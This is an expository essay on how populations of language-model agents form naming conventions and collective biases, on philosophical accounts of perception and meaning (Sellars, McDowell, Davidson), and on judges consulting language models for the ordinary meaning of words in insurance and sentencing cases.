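Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran this game with groups of 24 agents, all copies of one model. In each encounter, an agent chose one of ten letters, scoring 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. It could see the choices and scores from its last five encounters. The prompt described a game between two players and didn't mention a group. The researchers shuffled the list of letters for each agent every time, so that agents couldn't agree simply by choosing the first one listed.

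At first, several letters were about equally popular, but one quickly took over. With three of the four models, the whole group was using a single letter by round 15 (a round has as many encounters as there are agents). Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups that could choose from all 26 letters.

When the choice was between Q and M, agents with no history picked each about half the time, yet groups settled on M far more often. The table shows this result alongside a test of how firmly groups held to a letter. The researchers took a group that had agreed on one letter and added committed agents, which always chose the other. The counts come from the supplement to the preprint *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024).

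| Model | First choices that were M | Groups that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 | 49% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 51% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 50% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The critical share ranged from 2 per cent to 67 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent in similar experiments with people. A group of Llama 3.1 agents that started with Q drifted to M without any committed agents.

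The preference for M came from how agents responded to their histories. After failing twice, playing M against Q and then Q against M, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M next 85 per cent of the time. If the letters were interchangeable, an agent with the mirror-image history, Q against M and then M against Q, should have chosen Q just as often, but it did so only 45 per cent of the time. Tests of single agents without a history would miss this difference, which grows as agents keep meeting one another.

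### Whether the models already knew the game

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the models may only have been repeating what they had read about such experiments. They showed the game's description to 14 models and asked what it reminded them of. Most recognised a coordination game and said that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Many also predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg add that the rule of keeping the last matched word makes agreement trivial.

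Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) responded to both points in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They asked models whether they thought they were playing against one player or a population, and every answer was one player. An agent that believes this has no plan for the whole group. If every pair locked in its first match, some pairs would keep F and others J, and the group would never agree. Knowing about coordination games also gives an agent no reason to prefer M, or to give up a successful letter when a few committed agents keep playing another.

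The reply is convincing about the group's pattern, which no agent could have copied from a textbook. But it doesn't show that the models learned to coordinate on their own, because they received the rules and scores in English and most could already respond correctly after a match.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested how much the models' existing preferences mattered. Ten of twelve small, openly available models formed conventions in a game with 24 agents and ten names. Six did so within 50 encounters, the earliest point at which the test could register agreement. For five of these six, detailed records showed that the agents had matched in each of the first twenty encounters, always on the first name in the list. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent the list in a different order, those five models needed between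 75 and 129 encounters but still settled on that name. They evidently already preferred it, and the shared order had hidden the small amount of bargaining they needed to agree. By comparison, the simple agents in the classic naming game, which have no preferences, took about 2,076 encounters.

These groups also differed from people in how they gave up a convention. Of the seven models for which Bin Tareaf could estimate a critical share, two changed at 20 per cent and five at 30 per cent or more. The figure was between 21 and 25 per cent in the human experiments he used for comparison. Small changes to the prompt could also prevent a convention from forming. Phi-3 formed conventions in 90 per cent of games when a sentence described the agent's character, but in none when a table gave the same description. All these models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the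 results may not apply to the strongest current models.

### Larger groups and real words

Querying a language model for every move in a group of thousands would be slow and expensive. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) therefore recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history, then ran the game from those records. The choices were pairs of words such as "her" and "his" instead of letters.

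Groups of 24 agents sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents had, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes developed a preference that single agents lacked. For example, a single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". When the choice was between "her" and "his", two models' groups settled on one word and two on the other, although single agents of all four models had almost the same preferences.

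Chance mattered less as groups grew. GPT-4o agents given "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63 per cent of games at the smallest of four group sizes and in every game at the largest. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A company that tests a small group of agents may therefore misjudge how a large one will behave.

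The words still didn't describe anybody, so an agent that chose "African" had matched its partner's choice without calling anyone African. Three papers from 2026 vary other parts of the game, but their agents still score by matching arbitrary labels. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) places 16 agents in networks where each deals with only three neighbours. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) uses the recorded choices of four models to run games of up to 100,000 rounds, and *Indirect tipping* (2026) studies committed agents.

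### A shared word as a joint inference

Tadahiro Taniguchi of Kyoto University has developed a theory, collective predictive coding, in which words do concern objects. It extends to groups the idea of predictive coding, that a brain constantly predicts what it will sense and corrects itself when it is wrong. *Atom as an Agent* (2026) gives the example of several people who look at one apple and settle on a word for it. Each can then use the word to predict what they themselves will see, and the word links their different views.

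Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa (2026), in *From joint attention to shared symbols*, write the model for one object as

p(*w*, *z*, *o*) = p(*w*) × ∏ p_i(*z*_i | *w*) × p_i(*o*_i | *z*_i)

Here *w* is the shared word, *o*_i is what person *i* observes and *z*_i is that person's internal state. The symbol ∏ means that we multiply the terms for all the people together. In plain terms, a word makes some internal states more likely than others, and an internal state makes some observations more likely than others. The group faces the reverse problem of finding a word from everyone's internal states, and the answer is

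p(*w* | all the *z*_i) ∝ p(*w*) × ∏ p_i(*z*_i | *w*)

Suppose two cooks look into a pot from different sides, and "soup" and "stew" are equally likely beforehand. The first cook's internal state has a probability of 0.6 given "soup" and 0.3 given "stew". For the second cook, who can see large pieces of meat, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. Multiplying the two cooks' probabilities gives 0.12 for "soup" and 0.24 for "stew", so "stew" is twice as likely, although the first cook alone would have said "soup".

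The cooks can't look inside each other's heads to do this multiplication. Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Emergent Communication*, describe a naming game that does it for them. A speaker proposes a word according to how well it fits the speaker's own state. The listener accepts it with a probability equal to

min(1, p(*z* | proposed word) / p(*z* | current word))

where *z* is the listener's state. If the second cook currently says "stew" and hears "soup", she accepts with a probability of 0.2/0.8, or one in four. If she currently says "soup" and hears "stew", she always accepts. When they repeat this many times, she says "stew" two thirds of the time, which is the answer from the multiplication. Nobody scores points for matching.

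The 2026 paper tested this with two networks that saw ten scanned objects, including an apple, from different camera angles and had only numbers for words. Networks that accepted proposals by this rule became better at grouping the images by object, and agreed more often on a number, than networks that accepted every proposal or never communicated. The agents therefore settled on labels that tracked things outside them without using any human language. But the researchers arranged for both networks to look at the same object. Davidson's triangulation requires each to know that the other is looking, and the model leaves out how they would know this. Taniguchi and his co-authors say that the shared variable is "not by itself a social symbol".

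### What a model trained on the results inherits

Taniguchi and colleagues apply the theory to language models in their 2025 paper. On their account, people's sentences are samples from a joint inference that combines what the members of a society see and do. A model that learns to predict those sentences learns to approximate what they call a collective world model. People encode their experience in language, and the model decodes that language into internal states whose relations mirror those between states in people's minds. This would explain why text-trained models arrange colours and musical notes much as people do.

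The mirroring is less certain than the theory suggests. Good prediction doesn't guarantee a particular internal structure, although Taniguchi and colleagues say that a model must reproduce the structure of people's representations to predict their text well. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits predicted positions almost perfectly without learning Newton's law. People also leave a lot out of what they write, and they write to sell, flatter and entertain as well as to report what they see. Taniguchi and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence for their hypothesis is limited and that the hypothesis doesn't fully cover the practical side of language use.

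In the equation, each person contributes a term based on an observation of the object. A text-only model learns from the resulting words but has no observation to contribute, so it inherits meanings it did not help settle. A robot with a camera could add a term. If it saw a bone in the pot that neither cook could see, its evidence might change the word they all used.

Ten robots running the same model wouldn't necessarily provide ten times as much evidence as one. Multiplying the participants' terms assumes that their evidence is independent once the object is fixed. If the model mistakenly favours "stew" by two to one and all ten copies make the same mistake, the multiplication counts one error ten times and gives odds of 1,024 to one, which can make their agreement look like overwhelming evidence.

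### What the agents settled

The experiments support less than Baronchelli's claim, in the City St George's press release *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, that AI "negotiates, aligns, and sometimes disagrees over shared behaviours, just like us". The table shows what agents agreed on in each case, including the tangram game.

| Experiment | What the agents settled | What human language contributed |
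| --- | --- | --- |
| Letters (Ashery and colleagues) | Which letter to choose | The rules, and knowledge of similar games |
| Pairs of words (Flint and colleagues) | Which word to choose, with nothing for it to describe | The rules, and probably the words' associations |
| Tangrams (two copies of GPT-5) | Which figure a description picked out | Almost everything, since the descriptions were ordinary English |
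| Scanned objects (Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa) | Which number went with which kind of object | Nothing |

Human associations can't fully explain the first two rows. The supplement to the letters experiment reports that groups also developed a preference between random strings such as "XtmT2C", which mean nothing in English.

These agents couldn't dispute the norms they settled on. Ashery and colleagues define a convention as what everyone expects when several actions would work equally well, and their groups met that definition. But an agent saw only its partners' letters and the scores, so it couldn't tell a partner that Q was the wrong letter or ask why M was better. No agent had to defend its choice, and committed agents won by repeating theirs.

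To test Synthetic Sociality as Jelinek and colleagues describe it, researchers would need agents with different sensors and goals, objects with no agreed names, and a way for the agents to challenge one another. They could then secretly change an object that one agent can see and another can't. The agents have maintained a shared reference if they notice the disagreement, work out that they are still talking about the same object, and go back to look at it, but not if they merely adopt the more common label, as in a naming game.

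### How one could test quadrangulation

To avoid leaving people out, Jelinek and colleagues propose quadrangulation, which adds a person to the two agents and the object. The agents would have to treat an interpretation as incomplete until it took account of the person, who must remain able to contest it. The agents must have learned that they need the person, so it isn't enough for a supervisor to approve their actions from outside. A system fails if it settles on an interpretation that makes sense only among machines and shuts out human revision and disagreement.

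The paper gives no way to measure this, but the hospital example suggests one. Suppose the hospital's agents have come to call a patient "ready" when they expect the bed to be free within two hours, while nurses use the word for a patient who is well enough to go home. The nurses' right to object is of little use if they can't tell how the agents use the word, so a test should begin by giving nurses the agents' records and asking them to predict which new patients the agents will call ready.

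Next, a nurse should object to one case and explain why. The test has to measure how many agents change how they classify other patients, not just that one, including patients she never mentioned, and whether the change lasts after she leaves. The Llama 3.1 groups show why the later check matters, since any group that started with Q soon returned to M.

A nurse who joined 24 agents as one more player would make up 4 per cent of the group, far less than it took to change most of the models in these experiments. But a system that gives way to any single participant isn't safe either. One committed agent in 48 was enough to make Llama 3 abandon Q, and an intruder could exploit this. The test should therefore compare a nurse who gives a good reason with a stranger who only repeats a demand, and the agents should respond much more to the nurse.

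None of this would show whether the agents were using quadrangulation or just handling complaints well. To find out, testers would have to cut the agents off from all people and give them a new term to settle. Agents that had learned to depend on people would mark their interpretation as provisional and postpone any hard-to-undo action that relied on it. If they settled the term as quickly and acted on it as confidently as they had with people available, the nurse had only been an outside check. Testers would also need to record how often the agents waited for an answer, because a system that asked about every word would pass easily but be useless on a ward.

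Jelinek and colleagues refer to "the human subject" as if there were only one, but a nurse, a doctor and a patient may disagree about who is ready. Since the framework allows lasting disagreement, the agents should fail if they record one person's use of "ready" as final and stop responding to the others, but not for declining to side with the nurse.

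## Where the four questions run together

Adding up the answers to the four questions works only if the answers don't overlap. If one answer already contains another, adding them counts the same fact twice. Some philosophers have argued that perception, representation and meaning can't be separated in the way an assessment needs, and the PRMO definitions create a few more overlaps.

### Whether perception already needs concepts

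It seems that a diner can learn that her soup is hot just by feeling it, whatever else she knows. In 1956 the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, attacked this idea, which he called the myth of the given. By "the given" he meant knowledge that the senses supply unaided, without any learning. He pointed out that three claims that had tempted its defenders can't all be true:

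1. Anyone who senses a patch of red thereby knows that it is red.
2. Nobody has to learn how to sense.
3. People do have to learn how to know that something is red, since this means classing it with other red things.

The first two claims together imply that knowing something is red takes no learning, which contradicts the third. Sellars accepted that people have sensations but denied that having one is knowing anything. He thought a baby can have a sensation of red without seeing that anything is red.

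Sellars then asked what would turn a response into knowledge. Suppose a woman reliably says "This is green" when she looks at green things in normal light. Sellars thought she must also know that such reports are a reliable sign of green. That seems to start a regress, since she could only have learned this from earlier observations. He answered that she must now be able to cite earlier cases, but needn't have known what they showed when they happened. A child may say "green" correctly many times before any of it counts as knowledge. On this view, to call something knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say.

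The thermometer that lights up the words TOO HOT is reliable, but it can't justify what it displays. A robot that gave its readings less weight when steam fogged its camera would do a little better, because it would be keeping track of when its reports are good evidence. But Sellars also held that people become aware of things *as* red or hot only by learning a language. If he was right, a system can't perceive that soup is hot unless it has concepts and has learned to use words, so the question about perception depends on the questions about representation and meaning.

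John McDowell took this further in *Mind and World* (1994), and summarised his view in a lecture published in *Reason and Nature* (Willaschek, 2000). He starts from two attractive thoughts that seem to conflict. The first is that our thinking must answer to the impressions the world makes on us, or it wouldn't be about the world at all. The second is that an impression is a natural event, like a dent in wax, and so can't be a reason for believing anything. Davidson gave up the first thought, holding that only a belief can be a reason for another belief. McDowell gives up the second. He argues that learning a language changes people's nature, so that their impressions already have conceptual content. When the diner sees steam coming off the bowl, the sight draws on the same concepts she would use in judging that the soup is steaming, but it comes to her without her making a judgement. In the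 same volume, Heßbrüggen-Walter compares this to a film hero whose martial arts training takes over at the sight of a villain, before he has decided to fight.

*Sellars vs. McDowell on the Structure of Sensory Consciousness* (deVries, 2011) explains that Sellars analysed a perceptual experience into a sensory and a conceptual component, whereas McDowell treats it as sensory consciousness shaped by concepts. An assessor who follows Sellars can ask whether a machine has the sensory component, the conceptual one or both. If McDowell is right, however, an adult's perception may have no separate sensory component to compare with a camera's signal.

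Babies and animals are the obvious difficulty for the view that perception depends on concepts. A dog steps round a hot pan, and a baby who can't yet talk reaches for a spoon and adjusts her hand when it moves. Both perceive where things are relative to themselves, and both can get this wrong. Non-conceptualists conclude that perception has some content that doesn't depend on concepts, and that human adults share it with infants and animals. Sellars could accept the facts about the dog and still deny that it has a reason for believing anything about the pan.

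That denial seems narrower than it first appears, because it concerns knowledge and justification, and the dog still perceives the pan in the ordinary sense. It is best to split the question in two. The first question is whether a system *senses* its surroundings, which doesn't depend on concepts or language and which engineers can test by moving the pan. The second is whether it *perceives that* the pan is hot, in a way that gives it a reason. This does depend on what the system represents, and perhaps on whether it has a language.

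Sellars's distinction also affects the question of experience. He noted that even defenders of the given hold that nobody has to learn to feel pain, but that knowing one is in pain takes concepts. If so, a system could conceivably feel something without being able to report it, and its silence would be no better evidence of whether it has feelings than a chatbot's claim to have them.

### Davidson's attack on conceptual schemes

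Davidson's triangulation argument is the best-known case for tying meaning to other people. He also rejected a picture of the mind that the PRMO framework seems to rely on, in which reality or raw experience arrives without concepts and a conceptual scheme gives it form. People with different schemes might then live in different worlds, so to speak. Davidson (1974) argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that nobody has made sense of this picture.

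Davidson assumed that people with different conceptual schemes must speak languages that cannot be translated into each other. Some writers say that a scheme organises reality or experience. Davidson replied that we can organise a cupboard only by arranging the things in it, and if two languages both arrange shirts and shoes, a translator can start from those shared objects. Others say that a scheme fits the evidence. He argued that to fit all possible evidence is just to be true, so a scheme different from ours would have to be a language that is largely true but impossible to translate.

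To show what is wrong with that, he used a condition that the logician Alfred Tarski had set for any theory of truth for a language L. For every sentence of L, the theory must imply a statement of the form

*s* is true in L if and only if *p*

where *s* names the sentence and *p* translates it into our language. For example, "La soupe est chaude" is true in French if and only if the soup is hot. Davidson thought this condition captured our best understanding of truth, and it relies on translation for every sentence. If so, we have no grip on the idea of a language that is true but untranslatable.

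One could object that we might fail to translate a language because of our own limits. Perhaps we could translate Saturnian, and Saturnians could translate Plutonian, although we couldn't translate Plutonian ourselves. Davidson asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. It's a good question, but it shows only that we might never be sure there was a Plutonian language, not that the idea of one makes no sense.

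Davidson's treatment of smaller differences is more convincing. Suppose a friend with good eyesight points at a ketch and calls it a yawl, a similar type of sailing boat. He may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may use the word "yawl" differently. We choose whichever reading makes better sense of everything else he says, and this requires us to assume he is right about most things. Davidson concluded that no evidence can force us to attribute such a difference to someone's beliefs rather than their concepts.

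Davidson thought he was defending objective truth. He held that without a scheme in between, we are in direct touch with familiar objects. *Is Internal Realism a Philosophy of Scheme and Content* notes that Richard Rorty drew a different lesson. Rorty suggested that we could drop the notion of representation and leave the dispute over realism behind. Anyone who accepts this can't then ask whether a model's representations correspond to reality.

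### Whether the framework can keep triangulation and the Real

Jelinek and colleagues describe Representation as turning perceptual experience into symbolic forms that make it intelligible, which sounds very like a scheme organising experience. They describe the Real as anchoring experience in the physical world and limiting what perception and representation can grasp. If they mean something that no concept applies to, they are describing the uninterpreted reality that Davidson rejected.

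Something that no concept applies to would also be useless for triangulation, because speakers could not be right or wrong about it. When Ann says "Cow" and Benoît says "Vache", each has to be able to think that the thing in the field is a cow, and to be wrong if it is plywood.

The weaker reading that makes the framework compatible with Gabriel also avoids this conflict. On that reading, the third corner of the triangle is an ordinary cow and the Real adds only that no description of the cow is complete, and Davidson could accept both claims.

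Jelinek and colleagues might see this as a loss, since they use the Real to explain why meaning always stays open to dispute. But Davidson's boat example offers another explanation. Two diners who disagree about whether the soup is "too salty" may differ about the soup or about the words, and the evidence need not settle which. That uncertainty is enough to keep an argument going, even if nothing lies beyond the reach of concepts. The framework could instead keep the stronger Real and drop Davidson, but it would then need its own argument that meaning takes more than one person.

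### The dispute between Fazi and Denson

The same problem has come up in a published exchange about language models. In *The Computational Search for Unity*, Fazi (2024) argued that a language model combines many scattered representations into a stable, if imperfect, whole. Fazi calls this whole *a* world rather than *the* world because the model has no access to anything outside it. For instance, a model can connect the English "sea" with the Italian "mare", but not with childhood summers by the Mediterranean.

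Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* (2025), agrees that the model produces genuine language but uses Davidson to deny that it has a closed world. If it did, we wouldn't be able to understand what it writes, and we plainly can. We also call it a hallucination when a chatbot recommends a book that doesn't exist, and this is a mistake only if the title was supposed to refer to a book in the world that readers share with the chatbot. Denson thinks a model's words connect with that world through the beliefs of the people who wrote its training text, and that this connection holds for the text as a whole rather than sentence by sentence.

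Fazi replied that hallucinations are mistakes only by our standards. The model produces them as it produces any other output, by generating a likely continuation, and for the model an output is true if it coheres with the model's own representations. People and machines share pieces of text, but not necessarily what the text means. Fazi therefore distinguishes three worlds: the machine's, ours and a shared one that we have to build, much as we would with visitors from another planet. Fazi also denies that this leads to relativism. Thomas Kuhn, whom Davidson criticized, came to think that different theories fail to match only in certain groups of terms, and people can learn to understand a foreign way of thinking without translating it.

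Fazi's account of truth is the weakest part of this reply. If coherence were enough for truth, a model's representations could hardly ever be wrong, and a state that can't be wrong isn't a representation in the sense used for testing. When researchers edited a square on Othello-GPT's internal board, its predictions cohered with the edited board but were wrong about the actual game, because the disc on that square had not changed colour. Under the rules of Othello, the moves determine which discs turn over, whatever anyone thinks, so it wouldn't help Fazi to answer that people invented the game and its rules.

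Denson's argument has a different gap, because it doesn't explain how a model's internal vectors are organised. Davidson was writing about speech that someone can interpret. Denson acknowledges that the vectors aren't speech, and concludes that translation can't fail when there is nothing to translate. That removes one reason for believing in a separate world inside the model, but leaves the structure of the vectors unexplained.

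Othello-GPT's internal board records "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, so the network divides up the board differently from a human spectator, as Fazi would expect. But anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert "mine" and "yours" into black and white, and one English sentence can explain both ways of dividing the board, as Davidson would expect. A large language model may have features that nobody ever manages to describe, but so far researchers have found differences of the kind Davidson thought we could understand, not a closed world.

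Much of the disagreement comes from using "world" in different senses. If the word means an organised set of internal states, Fazi's claim is about representation, and probes and interventions can test it. If it means a domain with its own truths, Davidson's objection applies. Denson's claim that a model's words concern our world is about reference, so it could be true whatever the model's vectors are like.

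### Definitions that change between people and machines

The PRMO framework defines Perception by experience in people and by sensing in machines, so a person and a robot can both get a "yes" under that heading without sharing anything the framework names. This problem comes from the definitions, not from a deep philosophical dispute, and using the sensing definition for both would fix it.

Representation has a similar problem. Jelinek and colleagues define it as the reworking of perceptual experience, then place language models at this level even though they say the models lack Perception. Under this definition, a system with no perceptual experience has nothing to rework. They add that models form "second-order abstractions" from what people have expressed, which suggests that they have a broader definition in mind. They could adopt the definition researchers use to test networks.

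The wording for Meaning also changes. At first it requires "a human subject", an object and other subjects, but later it requires only subjects with a shared orientation towards an object. Two robots that qualified as artificial subjects might meet the later version, yet Jelinek and colleagues say that such robots would not have meaning proper. This exclusion must rest either on the word "human" or on their remark that meaning involves experience. The first reason excludes every machine, but the second would admit one that had experiences. Jelinek and colleagues should choose one reason and defend it.

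The Real is the hardest to repair. Jelinek and colleagues say that language models lack access to it, even though they run on physical hardware, because they "do not share the subject's ontological substrate". If the substrate is the physical world, the hardware belongs to it as much as a brain does. If it is the human body, no machine could qualify, however many sensors it had and however often it was corrected by what happened in the world, and neither could an intelligent alien. A "no" under this heading would then reflect what the system is made of, which we knew before testing it.

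Jelinek and colleagues keep the Real partly as a reminder not to treat AI systems as human. That is reasonable, but the reminder isn't evidence about what a system understands. Assessors would do better to ask what observations of the world could show that the system is wrong, and whether its mistakes change it. Someone who thinks the body matters can still argue for that, but should name the relevant feature, such as having to stay alive, so that others can ask whether a machine might have it.

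With these repairs, the framework's definitions alone would no longer imply that language models are confined to Representation. Its main recommendation would still hold, because people have good reason to want a say in what words come to mean, whether or not machines mean anything by them.

### Which answers depend on others

| Question | What an assessor can settle on its own | What the rest depends on |
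| --- | --- | --- |
| What does the system represent? | Whether an internal state carries information about a chosen feature and affects the output | An account of what makes the state about that feature; for Davidson, having beliefs also requires communication |
| Do its representations answer to reality? | Whether its outputs are accurate, and what could correct them | Evidence that it has the representations in question |
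| Does it perceive? | Whether it senses changes around it from its own position | For perceiving *that* something is so, concepts, and on Sellars's view a language |
| Does it have experiences? | Nothing yet, because there is no accepted test | A theory of which systems have experiences |
| Do its words refer? | Where a word in its training text came from | On some theories, intentions, and so internal representations |
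| Does it settle meanings with people? | Whether it keeps to agreed names and accepts correction | Whether this counts as meaning depends on the account chosen; the PRMO account adds experience |

The middle column is the place to start because people can agree on it even if they disagree about the right-hand column. Four more rules follow from the overlaps between the questions.

1. **Count each reason once.** Suppose somebody established that a robot has no experiences. Under the PRMO definitions it could lose Perception, in the sense used for people, and Meaning as well. Being a machine, it would also lack the Real. That looks like three separate failures, but there are only two facts behind them. For the same reason, a score out of four would be misleading.
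2. **Separate exclusions from failures.** If a definition rules out every machine, write "excluded by definition". Write "failed" only where some machine could have passed.
3. **Give a disputed verdict with its condition attached.** State the evidence first, then the verdict under each definition that somebody involved actually holds. "It perceives that the soup is hot if reliability is enough, but not if it must also know that it is reliable" is more useful than a bare yes or no.
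4. **Say whether the dispute affects the decision.** If every definition leads to the same action, the people deciding can leave it open.

Suppose a care home wants to know whether its serving robot "can tell when the soup is too hot". Staff heat some bowls above 70 degrees and leave others cooler, and the robot holds back only the hot ones. But when steam covers its sensor, it serves every bowl. So the robot senses temperature in ordinary conditions. On Sellars's view, it doesn't know that the soup is hot, because it can't tell when its own readings are good evidence. Nobody has tested whether it feels anything. The care home doesn't need to settle either of these last two questions, but it does need to fix the sensor before the robot serves anyone.

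## A worked assessment of language models asked for the ordinary meaning of words

American courts usually give the words of a contract or statute their ordinary meaning, which is roughly what ordinary speakers of American English would take them to mean. Judges have long consulted dictionaries to find it. In two 2024 opinions, Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, suggested that they might consult language models as well. He printed his questions and the models' full answers, so anyone can check them.

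### The trampoline and the robbery

The Eleventh Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, considered whether an insurer owed James Snell a defence in a lawsuit. Snell had sunk a trampoline into the ground in a customer's yard, with a retaining wall around the pit and a decorative wooden cap, and a child was later hurt. His policy covered "landscaping" without defining the term.

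Newsom found the dictionaries unhelpful. One definition concerned plants, which would exclude paths and garden lights. Another required an aesthetic purpose, which would exclude levelling a yard to keep water out of the basement. Snell's work didn't look like landscaping to him in photographs, but he couldn't say why. So one of his clerks asked ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" It answered that landscaping means altering the visible features of an area of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes", and gave examples such as planting trees and installing paths, fences and water features.

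They then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. ChatGPT's answer was that it can be. Google Bard's answer was that it depends on the definition and is a matter of opinion, though its own list of typical landscaping projects had included building a retaining wall. The court didn't have to decide whether the installation was landscaping. Snell lost because he had stated in his insurance application that he didn't install recreational equipment, and Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy.

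In the other case, Joseph Deleon asked a cashier for cigarettes, pointed a gun at him when the register opened, and left about a minute later with cash and stamps. Nothing in the record indicates that he touched the cashier. Federal guidelines recommend a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. In *United States v. Deleon*, Judge Rosenbaum (2024) wrote for the court that its earlier decisions required the longer sentence because they applied the phrase to any victim left with no alternative but to comply. In a separate opinion, she used dictionary definitions of "physically" and "restrained" to argue that those decisions were wrong.

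Newsom agreed with her, but he knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase, so he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for its ordinary meaning, ten times each. The wording of the 30 answers varied, but he found a "common core" in them: physical restraint requires force applied through the body or some object.

In his appendix, four of Claude's ten answers list blocking someone's path as physical restraint, but none of ChatGPT's or Gemini's do. He doesn't discuss this difference, which wouldn't have mattered to Deleon but could matter to a robber who stands in a doorway. Rosenbaum cites decisions from two other appeals courts that upheld longer sentences for armed robbers who had blocked a victim's path or a bank's doors.

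The models' answers didn't decide either case. Joshua Deahl, a judge on the District of Columbia's highest court, dissented in *Ross v. United States* (2025) and asked ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in a hot car is harmful. That question is about dogs and heat, so evidence about the ordinary meaning of words doesn't help to assess this use of ChatGPT. In August 2026, Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* examined whether courts should use models to define words in insurance policies, which was still an open question for practising lawyers.

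### What a judge would be relying on

Newsom claims that models can make useful predictions about how ordinary people use words. To assess this claim, we have to specify which models it covers, what they were given and which period's usage they should predict. He used the free versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash in *Deleon*, but names only ChatGPT and Bard in *Snell*. Each model received a short question, without the policy or the photographs. For Snell's policy, the relevant usage is from 2017, because American courts give words the meaning they had when the text was adopted.

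The claim also treats defining a word and applying it as the same ability. Newsom came to think that asking for a definition was the better use of a model, since the judge would still apply the word to the facts. But ChatGPT's definition of landscaping seems to cover paving a drive or building a tennis court, which many people would call construction, so it doesn't resolve the difficult part of Snell's case any more than the dictionaries did. A good definition also doesn't show that a model would apply the word as people do, since GPT-4o could explain a rhyme scheme and then fail to follow it.

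Pruss and Allen argue that inferring ordinary meaning from models still requires judges to use discretion. Choosing the question is part of that discretion. A judge who asked only for a definition would read that practical projects count, while one who asked Bard about the trampoline would read that there is no right answer.

Researchers could test this version of the claim: "Given the policy's wording and a description of the work, this version of the model can predict, to within ten percentage points, what share of American adults would have called the work 'landscaping' in 2017." The ten-point limit is arbitrary, and a court might want a stricter one. But this version specifies what would count as a mistake, unlike the request for a definition.

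### Whether the model has a stable boundary for the word

To make that prediction, a model has to represent roughly where people stop using the word "landscaping" and how much they disagree near that boundary. Associating the word with lawns and shrubs isn't enough. If the model represents the boundary and the disagreement, its answer about the trampoline shouldn't depend on how someone phrases the question.

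In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this with 138 short insurance disputes based on real policies. They put each dispute to 15 models in nine wordings. In one, they asked whether the customer was covered, "yes or no". In another, they reversed the two options, and in others they asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that the customer was, or was not, covered. The correct reply might change from yes to no, but the verdict on coverage should have stayed the same. Only nine of the 2,070 pairs of model and dispute produced the same verdict in all nine wordings.

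That figure makes the models look worse than they were. Some of them were tiny, and three gave the same verdict on all 138 disputes when asked the plain yes-or-no question. One wording asked whether the model disagreed that the customer was not covered, which would confuse many people too. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, gave the same verdict under all nine wordings on only five disputes, but under seven or eight of them on another 120. Even so, when Purushothama and colleagues set aside the four most troublesome wordings, the verdicts under the remaining five agreed in only a third of cases. They also describe a study by Choi, who had a model write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes and found considerable sensitivity to wording.

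Some of this instability may come from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that results varied much less between prompts when another language model judged the answers, and they conclude that modern models are more robust than researchers had believed. Their study isn't about law, but Purushothama and colleagues report that Petersen and others later tried GPT-5 on similar insurance disputes and found it fairly stable when it reasoned before answering.

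Stable verdicts are still only indirect evidence that a model represents the boundary of "landscaping", since a model that answered "covered" to everything would also be perfectly stable. Stronger evidence would come from finding an internal state that separates landscaping from other outdoor work, and showing that changing it changes the verdict in every wording. Nobody seems to have tried this with the words in Newsom's cases. The models plainly have the word's associations, but whether they also represent its boundary is unknown.

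### Whether it tracks what people say

When a model answers a medical question, its training text is only evidence about the disease. But a court asking what "landscaping" ordinarily means wants to know how people use the word, and the training text is itself some of that usage. Newsom relies on this when he points out that training data range from doctoral theses to comment threads, and so cover far more usage than any judge has met.

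But the data leave out most speech and contain a great deal of writing *about* words, such as dictionary entries and forum arguments over definitions. Purushothama and colleagues suspect that a model asked for an ordinary meaning draws mainly on this commentary rather than on how people use the word when they aren't thinking about it. If they are right, a judge who consults a model after the dictionaries will get an answer based partly on the same dictionaries.

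The direct test compares models with people. About 1,340 American English speakers had already judged the same 138 disputes, with around 30 answers for each. GPT-4's probabilities for "covered" and "not covered" accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in the share of people who said "covered", the best result of any model. Even a perfect model would not have accounted for all the variation, because a share based on 30 people can easily be off by nine percentage points. With the most favourable cut-off, which the researchers set using the human answers, GPT-4 matched the majority in 83 per cent of disputes. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority in 61 per cent.

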